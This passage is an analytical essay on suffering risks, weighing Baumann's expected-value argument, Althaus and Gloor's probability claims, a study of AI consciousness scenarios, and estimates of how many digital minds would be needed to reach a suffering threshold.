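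Whether a 0.1% chance of an s-risk is enough to make it a priority depends on how far the s-risk exceeds the cutoff. Baumann compares a future without severe suffering, a future with about as much suffering as now, and an s-risk. He argues that the difference between the second and third matters most, even after accounting for the s-risk's lower probability. Let B be the amount of suffering in the second future. A 0.1% chance of an s-risk with 1,000 B then adds about 1 B in expectation, no more than the certain difference between the first two futures. With 10⁹ B, the same probability adds a million B. Baumann's argument is therefore weak for s-risks that barely qualify and very strong for the largest ones. He recommends a moderate focus on the worst cases, not an exclusive one.

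Althaus and Gloor, in their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, call the probability of astronomical suffering "significant" and difficult to assess. They warn that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. This supports a claim about how much suffering there could be, not about whether it would outweigh happiness. On that balance, they are more optimistic about the average future than about the median one, but a positive average doesn't show that net-negative futures are improbable. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future with a surplus of 1,000 units of happiness and a 90% chance of one with a surplus of 50 units of suffering. The average is a surplus of 55 units of happiness, even though the future is 90% likely to be net-negative.

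In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) compare four futures, which differ in whether advanced AI systems are conscious and whether society believes they are. They judge the worst to be the one in which the systems are conscious but society believes they aren't, and warn that it could bring suffering on an unprecedented scale, possibly greater than that of the animals people use. That warning is closest to the historical definition with a low multiplier. Their ranking as a whole doesn't measure s-risk, though, because it also covers human disempowerment, geopolitical instability and human depravity, and the second-worst future is one in which AI systems aren't conscious but society believes they are.

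Drawing conclusions about s-risks from a forecast of how many digital minds will exist requires several further assumptions. If human suffering so far is 0.4 B, the historical cutoff of 1,000 B corresponds to about 5 × 10¹⁵ years of average human life. If a miserable digital year counts the same as an average human one, a trillion digital minds would take 5,000 years to reach that cutoff even if all of them were miserable, and 500,000 years if one in a hundred were. Faster minds would take less calendar time. The relative test also requires an estimate of X. Under the net-negative test, the number of minds makes no difference if the proportions stay the same, because doubling the population doubles both happiness and suffering.
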